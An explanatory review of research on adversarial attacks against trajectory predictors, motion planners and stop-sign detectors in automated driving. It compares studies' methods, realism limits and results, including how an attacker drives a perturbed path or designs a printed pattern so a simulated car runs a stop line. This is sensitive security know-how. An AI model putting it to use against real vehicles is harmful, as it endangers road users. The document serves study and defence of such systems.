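# Adversarial attacks on trajectory prediction and motion planning in automated driving

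## Background: from detected objects to a driving decision

In an automated driving system, trajectory prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds from their recent positions. Motion planning uses that estimate to choose the path and speed of the automated car under study, called the ego vehicle. An adversarial attack on either one deliberately arranges the traffic scene, or the data describing it, so that the system makes a wrong forecast or an unsuitable manoeuvre. Researchers began studying these attacks later than attacks on cameras and object detectors. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) claimed the first attack on prediction that respects the limits of real driving. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) claimed the first systematic study of excessive caution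 in planners as a security flaw.

For more than two decades, most developers built automated cars as a chain of separate modules (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). Engineers tuned each module separately and connected it to the next through a fixed interface. An attack on prediction or planning works through the data passed through those interfaces, so it helps to follow one ordinary scene from the sensors to the steering.

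### One scene, module by module

The ego vehicle travels in the left lane of a road with two lanes in the same direction. A grey car drives alongside in the right lane, slightly ahead and at the same speed, and its driver intends to stay there.

Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects. The data include camera images, radar returns, and point clouds from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes an open-source driving platform in which detectors process each frame separately and output the position, heading, shape and class of every object they find. For the grey car, the output is little more than "a car, this long, one lane to the right".

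The tracker matches detections across frames, gives the grey car an identity number and estimates its velocity. Autoware's tracker publishes the result ten times a second. A road user's recent positions form its history trajectory, which is the main input to the next module.

Prediction takes the history trajectory and returns future positions. The learned predictor in Apollo 6.0, Baidu's open-source driving system, reads two seconds of history at ten positions a second, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some predictors return one future path, and others return several, each with a probability. By default, Autoware derives its paths from the lanes of a stored map, but it also offers a learned model. For the grey car, the correct forecast is a straight line down the right lane.

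The planner receives a compact description of the car's surroundings. Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview* explains that Apollo adds a predicted trajectory to the record of each perceived obstacle, while Autoware sends each object's class, shape and predicted paths. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) describes this as typical of modular designs, whose interfaces often carry only selected quantities such as position, velocity and acceleration. Autoware's *Planning component design* also lists obstacle points and a grid of occupied space among the planner's inputs, but no camera image. If the forecast shows the grey car moving left, the planner therefore cannot check an image for a flashing indicator.

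Wan and colleagues divide planning into three layers: route planning, which selects roads on the map; behavioural planning, which chooses the manoeuvre (keep driving, stop, change lane); and local planning, which turns that choice into a precise path and speed profile. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) uses the names path, behaviour and motion planning for much the same three stages. According to Wan and colleagues, the behavioural layer of industry-grade systems generally consisted of hand-written rules in 2022. Developers also use Markov decision processes, a mathematical framework for choosing actions whose outcomes are uncertain. In the example, the behavioural layer compares the grey car's forecast path with the ego vehicle's intended path, finds that they do not cross, and chooses to keep driving.

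In Autoware, the behavioural layer then gives local planning a rough path, with points about a metre apart, and the area in which the car may drive. Local planning refines these into a trajectory that usually covers ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. A validation step, designed to be independent of the planning modules, checks the trajectory for safety. The control component uses the trajectory to compute a steering angle, a velocity and an acceleration. According to Autoware's *Control component design*, a gate then limits abnormal values in these commands, such as a sudden jerk of the steering.

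Zhang and colleagues took a scene of this kind from recorded traffic and shifted only the neighbouring car's path, by at most half a metre over three seconds and within speed and acceleration limits that a real car could meet. Before the change, the forecast's sideways error averaged 0.18 m. Afterwards the forecast leaned 1.27 m towards the ego vehicle's lane and crossed the ego vehicle's path, as if the neighbour were changing lanes. Apollo's planning logic tries to stop short of such a crossing, which here called for a deceleration of 12 m/s², beyond the maximum that the software allows for normal driving. That is more than the acceleration of gravity, and an ordinary car on ordinary tyres would struggle to achieve it, so the figure is best read as the planner's output. The group also reproduced a false lane change against Apollo 6.0 in a simulator, and the simulated car braked. The error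 arose in prediction, and the planner responded cautiously to it. The attack required no fault in detection or tracking, because the neighbour really was where the tracker placed it.

Newer cars do not always have these boundaries between modules. An end-to-end planner is a neural network, trained as a whole, that maps sensor data to a planned trajectory. Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a single network in 2024, and Nebot and Berrio Perez see the industry moving the same way. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses "end-to-end" more broadly, for systems whose learned parts are trained together around the final driving behaviour, whether or not some internal structure remains. Other systems are only partly modular. Autoware's optional learned planner replaces the rule-based one and reads tracked objects from before the prediction step. A false forecast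 from the prediction module would therefore not reach it, but the grey car's odd movements still would.

### Average error and worst error

Two numbers dominate the evaluation of predictors. Let d₁, d₂, …, d_T be the straight-line distances between predicted and true positions at each of T future time steps. The average displacement error (ADE) is their mean, (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T. The final displacement error (FDE) is the last of them, d_T. Suppose the grey car keeps to its lane at 15 metres per second while the predictor expects it to drift left:

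| Time | True position (forward, left) | Predicted position (forward, left) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m, 0 m | 15 m, 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| 2 s | 30 m, 0 m | 30 m, 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 3 s | 45 m, 0 m | 45 m, 3.0 m | 3.0 m |

The ADE is (0.3 + 1.2 + 3.0) / 3 = 1.5 m and the FDE is 3.0 m. With a lane width of about 3.7 m, a car that has moved 3 m to the left has its centre well inside the ego vehicle's lane.

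If the forecast is mirrored, the grey car appears to drift right by the same amounts, onto the hard shoulder. ADE and FDE don't change, but the ego vehicle no longer needs to brake. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear. In the example, the leftward deviation is 1.5 m before mirroring and minus 1.5 m after it. They treat an average deviation of half a lane width, about 1.85 m, as likely to change what the ego vehicle does. This is only a rule of thumb, since the average deviation in their own hard-braking case was 1.27 m. Scoring a planner's own trajectory by its distance from an expert's has the same weakness. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) found that deviations of similar size could mean a severe collision risk or a safe alternative, depending on their direction.

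Averaging over a dataset also hides rare, large errors. If a predictor errs by 0.3 m in 999 scenes and by 10 m in one, its mean error is only 0.31 m, and it would look very good in a table of results. Real predictors come close to this pattern even without an attacker. In *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, Park, Surana and colleagues (2025) examined a predictor called QCNet on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. QCNet predicted six paths for each road user, and only the one closest to the actual path was scored. The mean ADE was 0.374 m, but one case in a thousand exceeded 10.04 m, about 27 times the mean. These figures come from the model's training data, so unfamiliar scenes cannot explain the large errors.

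This is largely a result of training. A predictor learns by reducing its error over many recorded scenes, and most recorded driving is steady. U-turns and abrupt overtaking are rare, so errors on them add little to the total. Park and colleagues retrained QCNet with extra generated versions of the scenes it had failed on, and the one-in-a-thousand error on the same data fell to 3.02 m. The mean also fell, to 0.272 m, so the one-in-a-thousand error was still eleven times the mean. Some evaluations now report the tail directly. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) supplements ADE and FDE with the share of forecasts whose error exceeds a set tolerance.

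The 10 m error occurs once in a thousand cases, which matters a great deal for an accident rate but much less when an attacker is searching for such a case.

### What an attacker knows, and how researchers test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model produce a wrong output. Because the attacker uses the model to search for an alteration that causes an error, a change too small to mislead a person can be enough. In trajectory prediction, the altered input is a history of positions, and an adversarial trajectory is a drivable path chosen to make a predictor observing it forecast incorrectly.

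In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which small change in the path raises the error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, so must try many candidate paths and keep improving the best ones. Even black-box access can be hard to get, because an outsider cannot ordinarily query a manufacturer's predictor thousands of times, although anyone can download Apollo or Autoware and study the code. An attack can also require more access to find than to carry out. Wan and colleagues assume white-box access to the planner's code because they built their search tool for developers, but carrying out the attacks it finds requires nothing more technical than putting an object in the right place.

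Tests differ in whether the ego vehicle's decisions affect what happens next. In an open-loop test, the ego vehicle follows one fixed plan, or researchers score its output against a recording. In a closed-loop test, it replans as the scene unfolds. An open-loop test of the grey car can show that the forecast bent left at a given moment, but a closed-loop test is needed to show whether the ego vehicle would have braked for long. The predictor runs again a fraction of a second later with new positions, and the false lane change may disappear from the forecast before the ego vehicle has slowed much. Feedback can also help the attacker, because once the ego vehicle has slowed down, it faces a different scene and the traffic behind it has to react.

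### What an attacker can do, and to what end

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the attacker drives a vehicle near the ego vehicle along a computed path. The attack requires a car and precise driving, and the study suggests that software could do the steering. Wan and colleagues consider attackers who place ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles, at the roadside, or who use vehicles and pedestrians that behave normally. A box can be placed before the ego vehicle arrives, so it requires no precise timing. Neither method falsifies the sensor data, so better perception alone would not prevent these attacks. Even if a perfect detector correctly reported the swerving car or the cardboard box, the attack would still proceed.

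An attacker can instead alter the sensor data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes spoofing and jamming of sensors, as well as small perturbations of the signal that cause objects to be missed or misread. Such an attacker could shift the grey car half a metre in the data while the real car stays on its path. The predictor then receives the same misleading history as before, but this time a better sensor or a cross-check between lidar and camera might expose it. Poisoning training data is a separate threat that plants a fault or a hidden trigger in a model before deployment.

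The attacker may want to cause an unsafe action, such as a lane change into an occupied gap or a failure to brake for a car that is cutting in. The attacker may instead want an unnecessary stop, where the road is clear but the ego vehicle halts or gives up a turn it needs to make. Wan and colleagues call this semantic denial of service, because the software keeps running but the journey fails. The two goals can overlap. A car that brakes hard for an imaginary lane change has stopped unnecessarily and also endangered whoever is following, and the danger is greater on a motorway exit. Such misjudgements can also occur without an attacker, but an attacker can choose where and when they happen and can repeat them.

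### Why designers count on prediction and planning

No detector is right in every frame, and engineers do not require one to be, because later steps can compensate for brief or small mistakes. When one of Autoware's detectors misses the grey car, the tracker keeps the track and continues to publish an estimated position. Prediction and planning run repeatedly, so a bad forecast at one instant may be replaced at the next. Planners also add a safety buffer, extra clearance around detected objects, which compensates for a slightly misplaced box; Wan and colleagues give Apollo's as 0.4 m on each obstacle. Safety engineers can account for all this through allocation, which means dividing a vehicle-level safety requirement among components, each of which must then meet its share. If the safety argument accepts a detector that loses the grey car for a fraction of a second, it relies on the tracker,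 predictor and planner to handle the gap. Those three must then meet their own requirements, and a low average error on ordinary traffic does not show that they do so when another driver is choosing the input.

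## Experiments on recorded traffic: misleading prediction models

Most of the evidence on attacks against prediction comes from recorded traffic. A traffic dataset holds the positions of real road users, sampled several times a second. Researchers split a recorded scene into a history and a future, give a predictor the history, and compare its forecast with what the driver did next. In an attack study, they also slightly alter one vehicle's history before running the predictor, then measure how far the forecast moves. The method requires no car or test track, and anyone who has the dataset and the model can repeat it on hundreds of scenes.

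### Searching for a misleading path

Later studies mostly follow the procedure that Zhang and colleagues set out in 2022. They add a perturbation, a small shift of each recorded position, to the history of a vehicle near the ego vehicle. They recompute the other inputs that depend on position, such as velocity. They then search for the shifts that raise the forecast error most while keeping the path within the limits of normal driving.

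The search can pursue any of six objectives. Two are ADE and FDE. The other four are the average deviations to the left, right, front and rear. For T future time steps, with predicted position pₖ and true position sₖ at step k, the deviation in a chosen direction is

D = (1/T) × [(p₁ − s₁)·r₁ + (p₂ − s₂)·r₂ + … + (p_T − s_T)·r_T]

Here rₖ is a unit vector in the chosen direction, and the dot product gives the component of the error in that direction. "Forward" is the direction from one true position to the next, and rotating it gives the other directions. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a large D means that the forecast is consistently off in one direction.

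One limit applies to position: no point may move by more than 1 m. In these datasets a city lane is about 3.7 m wide and a car about 1.7 m, which leaves 1 m on each side of a centred car, so the altered path stays in its lane. A further set of limits applies to motion. For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of speed, of acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and of the rate at which both accelerations change. Every value on the altered path had to lie within three standard deviations of the mean, a range that holds about 99.7% of values in a normal distribution. The resulting limits differ widely between datasets:

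| Dataset | Traffic | History / forecast | Sampling | Limit on acceleration along the road | Limit on sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | City | 3 s / 3 s | 2 per second | 9.91 m/s² | 1.91 m/s² |
| NGSIM | Highway | 3 s / 5 s | 5 per second | 1.46 m/s² | 0.62 m/s² |
| nuScenes | City, with map | 2 s / 6 s | 2 per second | 2.55 m/s² | 0.94 m/s² |

The group checked the limits by hand and judged them reasonable, but the Apolloscape limit of 9.9 m/s² is generous. It is about the acceleration of gravity, which an ordinary car approaches only in an emergency stop.

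If a perturbation Δ breaks any limit, the method replaces it with θΔ, where θ is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which every limit holds. Because θ scales the whole perturbation, a violation at one point weakens the attack at every other point too.

Zhang and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the white-box search, starting from random shifts. In each of up to 100 rounds, the method scales the shifts to fit the limits, runs the predictor, calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each coordinate, and adjusts every coordinate accordingly. They used particle swarm optimisation for the black-box search, which tests ten candidate perturbations at once. Each candidate moves partly towards its own best solution so far and partly towards the best found by any of the ten.

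Misleading every forecast over a few seconds is harder than misleading just one, because the attacker cannot tune the shifts for each forecast separately and needs a single longer path that works as the history for all of them.

### Results on three datasets

Zhang and colleagues attacked three publicly available predictors that performed well at the time. FQA uses only positions, GRIP++ also uses heading, and Trajectron++ adds vehicle dynamics and, optionally, a map. Trajectron++ predicts several possible paths, of which the group scored the most probable. They randomly selected 100 scenes from each dataset. Only nuScenes includes the map needed for the map-based version of Trajectron++, so they tested ten combinations of model and dataset.

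When the attack had white-box access and targeted a single forecast, it raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. Forecasts deviated by an average of 2.03 m sideways and 3.84 m along the road. In 62.2% of attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 m, which is half a lane width. That share appears to include deviations forwards and backwards, where half a lane width is not a meaningful threshold, so it should not be read as the rate of false lane changes.

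A model's accuracy on ordinary traffic was a poor predictor of its error under attack. On NGSIM, the attack raised Trajectron++'s ADE from 2.31 m to 9.64 m. FQA's ADE was higher before the attack, at 5.44 m, but rose only to 7.05 m. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the features each model uses. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so shifts earlier in the history have little effect. Trajectron++ uses many features, most of which the attacker influences by changing the path.

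The group studied Apolloscape more closely. When the attack targeted a single forecast, 53.6% of deviations exceeded 1.85 m, and the mean sideways deviation was 2.49 m. When one path had to mislead every forecast for three seconds, those figures fell to 22% and 0.95 m. ADE still rose by 142%, compared with 239% for a single forecast. The three-second results are more relevant to a car that replans continually.

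The attack also worked with much smaller shifts. When every position stayed within 0.2 m of the recording, which is probably within a human driver's normal drift, ADE for a single forecast rose by 86%, and 27% of deviations still exceeded half a lane width. The error under attack stayed about the same when the group deleted half or all of the surrounding road users, so the misleading information lies almost entirely in the attacker's own path.

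An attacker can use the same search to conceal a manoeuvre. In one Apolloscape scene, a vehicle was moving into the ego vehicle's lane, and GRIP++ forecast this correctly. When Zhang and colleagues altered the vehicle's path to push the forecast to the right, the model predicted that the vehicle would continue straight. The lane change appeared in the forecasts about 2.5 seconds later than before, which leaves the ego vehicle less time to brake.

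A map gives the predictor information that the attacker cannot change by driving. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a map to Trajectron++ lowered ADE by 22% on ordinary paths and 31% on adversarial ones. Their individual results for nuScenes give different percentages. There, the map cut ADE by 49% without an attack (from 5.31 m to 2.69 m) and by 22% with one (from 8.73 m to 6.81 m). Under attack, the model with a map made smaller errors by both sets of figures, but in the individual results the attack multiplied its error by 2.5, compared with 1.6 for the model without a map.

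### Could a car drive these paths?

Within months, *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) raised the first serious objection, arguing that dataset statistics are too crude to describe what a vehicle can do. It noted that nuScenes contains accelerations above 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach. The three-standard-deviation rule excludes those extremes (the limit in the table is 2.55 m/s²), so this example is weak evidence against the earlier attack.

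The lack of any direct limit on curvature, which is one divided by the turning radius, was a more serious gap. Sideways acceleration equals speed squared times curvature, so at 1 m/s a sideways limit of 0.94 m/s² permits a turning radius of about 1.1 m, while an ordinary car needs 5 m or more.

AdvDO avoids this by searching over a driver's controls and deriving the positions from them. It uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as a two-wheeled vehicle with a position (x, y), a heading h and a speed v. The controls are acceleration a and curvature κ. Over a short time Δt the model updates the state as follows:

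- v becomes v + a·Δt
- h becomes h + v·κ·Δt
- x becomes x + v·cos(h)·Δt
- y becomes y + v·sin(h)·Δt

Any sequence of controls within a vehicle's limits then produces a path that the vehicle could follow, at least in this simplified model, which ignores tyre slip. Since nuScenes supplies only two positions a second, too few for a reliable estimate of acceleration or curvature, the method first reconstructs a denser path through the recorded points and works out the controls from that. It then changes the controls by gradient descent to reduce a loss with four terms:

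L = l_obj + α·l_col + β·l_bh + γ·l_dyn

The term l_obj represents the attacker's goal of increasing the forecast error. l_col penalises coming close to other vehicles, l_bh penalises straying more than about 1 m from the original path, and l_dyn penalises speeds, headings, accelerations and curvatures outside a vehicle's normal range. The weights α, β and γ set how much each penalty counts against the goal.

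Cao and colleagues compared the methods on 150 nuScenes scenes with two predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. In AgentFormer, one road user's past can directly affect the forecast for another. They also built a corrected version of the earlier attack, with realistic vehicle limits and a bound on curvature. They tested two forms of AdvDO. One lets the vehicle's present state change, so the altered path may end in a slightly different place, and the other keeps that state as recorded. The table gives ADE in metres, with the share of the earlier attack's paths that broke the curvature limit in brackets.

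| Predictor | No attack | Earlier attack | Earlier attack, corrected | AdvDO, present state free | AdvDO, present state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, map | 1.83 | 2.34 (10%) | 1.88 | 3.39 | 2.23 |
| AgentFormer, no map | 2.20 | 2.66 (9%) | 2.20 | 3.81 | 2.54 |
| Trajectron++, map | 1.88 | 2.53 (12%) | 1.93 | 3.20 | 2.48 |
| Trajectron++, no map | 2.10 | 2.76 (14%) | 2.17 | 3.58 | 2.49 |

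The corrected attack had almost no effect, while AdvDO caused much larger errors without any violations. Cao and colleagues take the violation rates as confirmation that the earlier attack generates unrealistic paths, but the rates do not show that its success depended on those paths. About nine in ten of the earlier paths stayed within the curvature limit, so violations alone may not explain why the effect almost vanished after the correction. The scaling rule may also have contributed, because under stricter limits a breach at one point shrinks the shifts at every point. AdvDO's results show that misleading paths exist within realistic limits, although the earlier search performs badly under them.

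Cao and colleagues also showed 50 of their paths to five licensed drivers, who on average judged that only 2.2 of the paths broke traffic rules.

Two other groups also found that the earlier attack produced some unrealistic paths. In *SA-Attack*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) found that peak acceleration exceeded 6 m/s², which they take as the usual maximum for an ordinary car, in about 10% of the earlier attack's paths. In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) got far worse results when they reran the attack on 1,024 left turns made by 16 people in a driving simulator. The average acceleration exceeded 30 m/s² for every attack objective, and the average curvature implied a turning radius of 5 cm or less.

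The sampling rate probably explains much of the gap between those results. Moving one point on a steady path by 0.2 m implies an acceleration of 2 × 0.2 m divided by the square of the time step. That is 1.6 m/s² at two positions a second, but 40 m/s² at ten, the rate used in the driving-simulator data. A low sampling rate can therefore make a path's accelerations look small even when nobody could drive it smoothly.

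SA-Attack shows that smooth paths can mislead prediction models. Yin and colleagues first searched within 1 m of the recorded path for a shape that the predictor was sensitive to, whether or not a car could follow it. They then simulated a vehicle steering along that shape by pure pursuit, a path-following method that repeatedly aims at a point ahead of the vehicle. The distance to that point grows with speed, and a limit on how quickly curvature can change keeps the steering realistic. Peak acceleration stayed within 1.8 m/s² in every scene. Across five combinations of Trajectron++ or GRIP++ with nuScenes or Apolloscape, ADE rose by 120% and FDE by 82%.

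The 120% figure is the rise in error when all five settings are pooled. Averaging the five separate percentage rises instead would give about 159%. Because the result depends on how the settings are combined, comparing headline percentages from different papers does not show which attack is stronger.

### The true future after an altered past

For all these scores, it is unclear what should count as a wrong forecast, because the researchers alter the vehicle's past but usually take the true future from the unaltered recording. If the altered path leaves the vehicle half a metre to the left and pointing slightly outwards, the vehicle may no longer be able to follow the recorded future. A forecast that differs from the recording could then be a fair estimate of where the vehicle would go.

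AdvDO adds much less error when it cannot change the vehicle's present state. For AgentFormer with a map, the attack added 1.56 m to ADE when that state was free, but only 0.40 m when it had to match the recording. Across the four models, the constrained attack added between a fifth and just under half as much error as the free one. Some of the difference is legitimate, because a real attacker may choose where to be when the forecast begins. But the larger figures come from comparing a forecast made from one starting state with a future recorded from another.

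Yin and colleagues similarly objected that AdvDO's paths drift away from the original and join the recorded future unnaturally, so they make the altered path end at the first recorded future position. Schumann and colleagues alter the future path as well, so that the whole drive is physically continuous and keeps to the original manoeuvre. For example, if a vehicle turned left in the recording, an altered path that makes it appear to be going straight on must still allow it to turn left.

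In the left-turn scenes, Trajectron++ had an ADE of 0.115 m without an attack. The earlier attack raised it to 3.07 m, and an attack through the vehicle's controls raised it to 1.03 m. Requiring the future path to stay close to the recorded turn as well reduced the error to 0.25 m, about twice the normal error but only a small fraction of a lane width. The forecasts covered just 1.2 seconds and a single manoeuvre, so this figure does not carry over to a six-second forecast on nuScenes. Even so, it gives reason not to treat errors of several metres as typical of what a driver could cause.

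The same study proposes a different goal, which the authors consider more dangerous than a false alarm. The attacker plans a path that will hit the ego vehicle and alters it so that the forecast stays close to the original, harmless one. Average error would be a poor measure of such an attack, because an error of a couple of metres at the right moment is enough to hide the collision.

### Attacking with less knowledge of the model

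On Apolloscape, Zhang and colleagues' black-box search did about as well as their white-box search, which had full access to the predictor. They explain this by the small size of the problem, since a history is only a few points on a plane and the limits confine each point to a narrow area. The white-box search did find smaller perturbations.

An attacker who cannot query the target could prepare the path on a different model and hope that it transfers. Zhang and colleagues found that 90.25% of transferred paths raised the new model's error by some amount. They measured transfer as the error on the new model divided by the error on the model for which they had designed the path, averaged over the six objectives. This ratio was 61% to 65% for paths moved to FQA, 40% to 43% for GRIP++, and only about 16% for Trajectron++, where some of the error would be present without any attack. Cao and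 colleagues used a stricter measure, which counts only the increase in error, and found transfer of at least 77% between versions of the same network with and without a map. Knowing the design of the target's predictor therefore seems to help a good deal.

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduced the required feedback to a yes or no. The attacker sets a threshold, such as a forecast that deviates 2 m to the left, and learns only whether a given path reaches it. The search starts from a heavily altered path that succeeds. It then alternates between a sideways step, which keeps roughly the same distance from the recorded path, and a step towards the recorded path. It accepts a step only if the attack still succeeds, and follows the boundary between success and failure until it finds a successful path close to the recorded one.

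The group tested GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 scenes from each of two datasets. They aimed for a deviation of 2 m sideways or 3 m along the road and required the finished path to satisfy the vehicle model from SA-Attack. Without a map, between 76% and 81% of attacks succeeded. When Trajectron++ used a map, 41% succeeded, which is stronger evidence for the value of a map than the earlier error figures. Separate attacks on accuracy raised ADE by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2 while changing the path by an average of 0.12 m to 0.45 m.

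The deviations, such as a mean of 2.03 m to the left for GRIP++ on Apolloscape, are a poor measure of the worst case. The search shrinks the perturbation until the attack only just succeeds, so the deviation always ends up near the chosen threshold.

The paper presents yes-or-no feedback as typical of real attacks, which is doubtful because producing that feedback requires checking the predictor's forecast against the recorded future, and a passing driver can see neither. The comparisons allowed 1,000 queries for each scene, and one illustrated example took 2,007. Nobody can replay a moment of real traffic that often. The method would be useful to someone who has a copy of the predictor, or a close substitute, and can prepare paths in advance.

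### Which predictors have researchers tested?

Much of this evidence concerns old models. GRIP++ dates from 2019, Trajectron++ and FQA from 2020, and AgentFormer from 2021. SA-Attack and DTP-Attack tested only GRIP++ and Trajectron++, so even the March 2026 results are for models more than five years old.

Newer prediction models have been studied in less detail. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, present a shared testing platform that supports later predictors, including MTR and Wayformer, and includes attacks on both positions and controls. They report that current state-of-the-art models are vulnerable to targeted attacks. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) repeat this judgement in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. Newer architectures have evidently not removed the weakness, but the effect sizes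 measured on Trajectron++ may not apply to them. Apart from Zhang and colleagues' simulator run on Apollo 6.0, all these studies tested attacks on research models, and none tested the predictor of a commercial robotaxi.

In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (May 2026), Mohan, Xie and colleagues trained three models on recordings from intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. Two learned by imitating recorded driving, one with a plain neural network and the other with a transformer. The third was trained partly to produce paths that a separate network could not tell from a human driver's. All three forecast the ego vehicle's path, so they are closer to simple planners than to predictors of other traffic.

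Each model takes 97 numbers as input: four for the ego vehicle's motion, three for its lane, eight for each of the ten nearest road users, and ten flags that show which of those ten slots are occupied. The attack could change every number by up to 0.05. The group ran the models on live data in an Audi Q8 without connecting them to the steering or brakes. Final errors were below 0.1 m without an attack. A single-step attack raised them to 1.9–3.0 m, and ten-step projected gradient descent raised them to 5.3–8.0 m. None of the three models was consistently more robust than the others.

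The physical size of a 0.05 change depends on the input's unit. It shifts another car's position by 5 cm, but for lane curvature, assuming the usual unit of one per metre, it can turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m. The attack could also alter the flags, which no road user controls. Nobody could produce such an input by driving, and Mohan and colleagues assume that the attacker has already bypassed or compromised perception. Their results therefore show how sensitive small driving networks can be to false data inside the car, but they do not add to the evidence on adversarial trajectories.

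### Knowing the future, and causing a crash

Searching for the largest forecast error requires the true future paths, because the error is measured against them. AdvDO and SA-Attack both assume that the attacker knows the future path of every road user in the scene. A recording contains these paths, but an attacker on the road would have to predict them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption for their own attack. In 75 Apolloscape scenes, the attacker saw the first three seconds of traffic, used GRIP++ to forecast everyone else's movements over the next three, and computed a path from those forecasts. The attack kept 95% of its effect, which fits their finding that surrounding traffic hardly influences the result. However, the test covered only one model and one dataset, and AdvDO and SA-Attack include no similar check.

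The attacker must also drive the path accurately, and the ego vehicle must observe it accurately. In experiments on recorded traffic, the altered positions go straight into the predictor. In a car, they would first pass through detection and tracking, whose errors might hide a shift of 0.2 m or make it harmless. The surrounding vehicles also keep to their recorded paths whatever the attacker does, so their drivers never react by braking, making room or sounding the horn.

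Forecast errors do not necessarily cause crashes, as Cao and colleagues point out. They repeated their measurements with each error weighted by how strongly it would affect the ego vehicle's plan. AdvDO raised ordinary ADE by 70% to 85%, but weighted ADE by only 40% to 53%. Some of the largest errors evidently concerned vehicles that the ego vehicle could ignore. When the group connected the misled predictors to planners, most scenes still ended without a collision.

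## Simulated driving: how much of an attack reaches the car's behaviour

Researchers test whether one module's error changes how a car drives by connecting that module to the ones that follow it and running them together in a simulator. As the simulated car brakes, steers or carries on, its new position determines what its sensors register next. Attacks on perception are a useful first test of what the later modules can absorb, because a detection error must pass through tracking and planning before it affects the brakes.

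### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested printed patterns that prevent a camera-based detector from recognising a stop sign. Earlier studies had reported only how often the detector missed the sign, not whether a car would fail to stop. The group used three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and four detectors: versions 2, 3 and 5 of YOLO, which is a fast single-pass design, and the slower Faster R-CNN.

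They printed full-size signs, stood them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, along the path a car would drive. From the film they calculated how often each detector recognised the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In the SVL simulator, they then deleted stop-sign detections at random to match these rates. The simulated car also used a standard tracker, a lane-following planner from Apollo and conventional speed and steering controllers. It approached the sign ten times at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 mph.

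Four of the five attack-detector pairings hid the sign in 41% to 71% of frames, averaged over the distance ranges, and the fifth hid it in 5%. The simulated car stopped at the line in every run. With 30 runs for each pairing, the true rate of failing to stop could still be nearly 10%, but that is far below the rates at which the first four pairings hid the sign.

The attacks failed because most of the misses happened too far from the sign. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop, and between 15 m and 20 m from the sign, YOLO v3 still recognised it in 90.4% of frames under the SIB attack. A tracker deletes an object only after several missed frames in a row (six in Apollo). If each frame has a 9.6% chance of a miss and the misses are independent, as they were in this simulation, the chance of missing six given frames in a row is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million. On a real road, consecutive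 frames look alike, so misses probably come in runs and the tracker would lose the sign more often than this calculation suggests.

The averages also overstate the attacks' effect. RP2 had the highest score, 71.2%, against YOLO v2. But that detector recognised no sign beyond 20 m, with or without the pattern. Its average miss rate for an ordinary sign, calculated the same way, is 66.4%, so the pattern added only about five percentage points.

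### Designing the attack for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then changed how the patterns are computed. An attacker optimises a pattern over many simulated views of the sign, so that it works from different distances. The earlier attacks sampled the sign's size in the image uniformly, but a moving car does not see all sizes equally often. For a camera of focal length f, a sign of width L at distance D has an image size of s = L·f / D. If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at constant speed v while the camera takes η images a second, the number of images taken by the time the sign reaches size s is

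F(s) = (D₀ − L·f / s) · η / v

The number of images per unit of size is the derivative, η·L·f / (v·s²). Most images therefore show a small sign, and the new attack samples each size with a probability proportional to 1/s².

The second change restricts the optimisation to distances between the car's minimum braking distance and the detector's maximum range. Hiding the sign makes little difference once the car is too close to stop in time, and the detector can't detect the sign from beyond its range anyway. The table shows the share of frames in which YOLO v5 missed the sign with no attack, with the original FTE pattern and with the redesigned one.

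| Distance to sign | No attack | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |

At 35 mph the car needs about 20 m to stop. The redesigned pattern hid the sign almost completely until the car was that close, and the car crossed the stop line in all ten runs. At 30 mph it crossed the line in eight. At 25 mph, where the car can start braking as late as about 10 m away, it stopped every time. After a further adjustment to the pattern, it failed to stop in only one run in ten.

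The average violation rate across six combinations of attack and speed rose from zero to about 70%. Sampling realistic sizes alone raised it to 20%, and restricting the distances alone raised it to 28%. The group left out three faster approaches with YOLO v2 and v3, saying they counted only settings in which the car always obeyed an ordinary sign. But their first set of results also lists no violations at those speeds, and they do not explain the difference.

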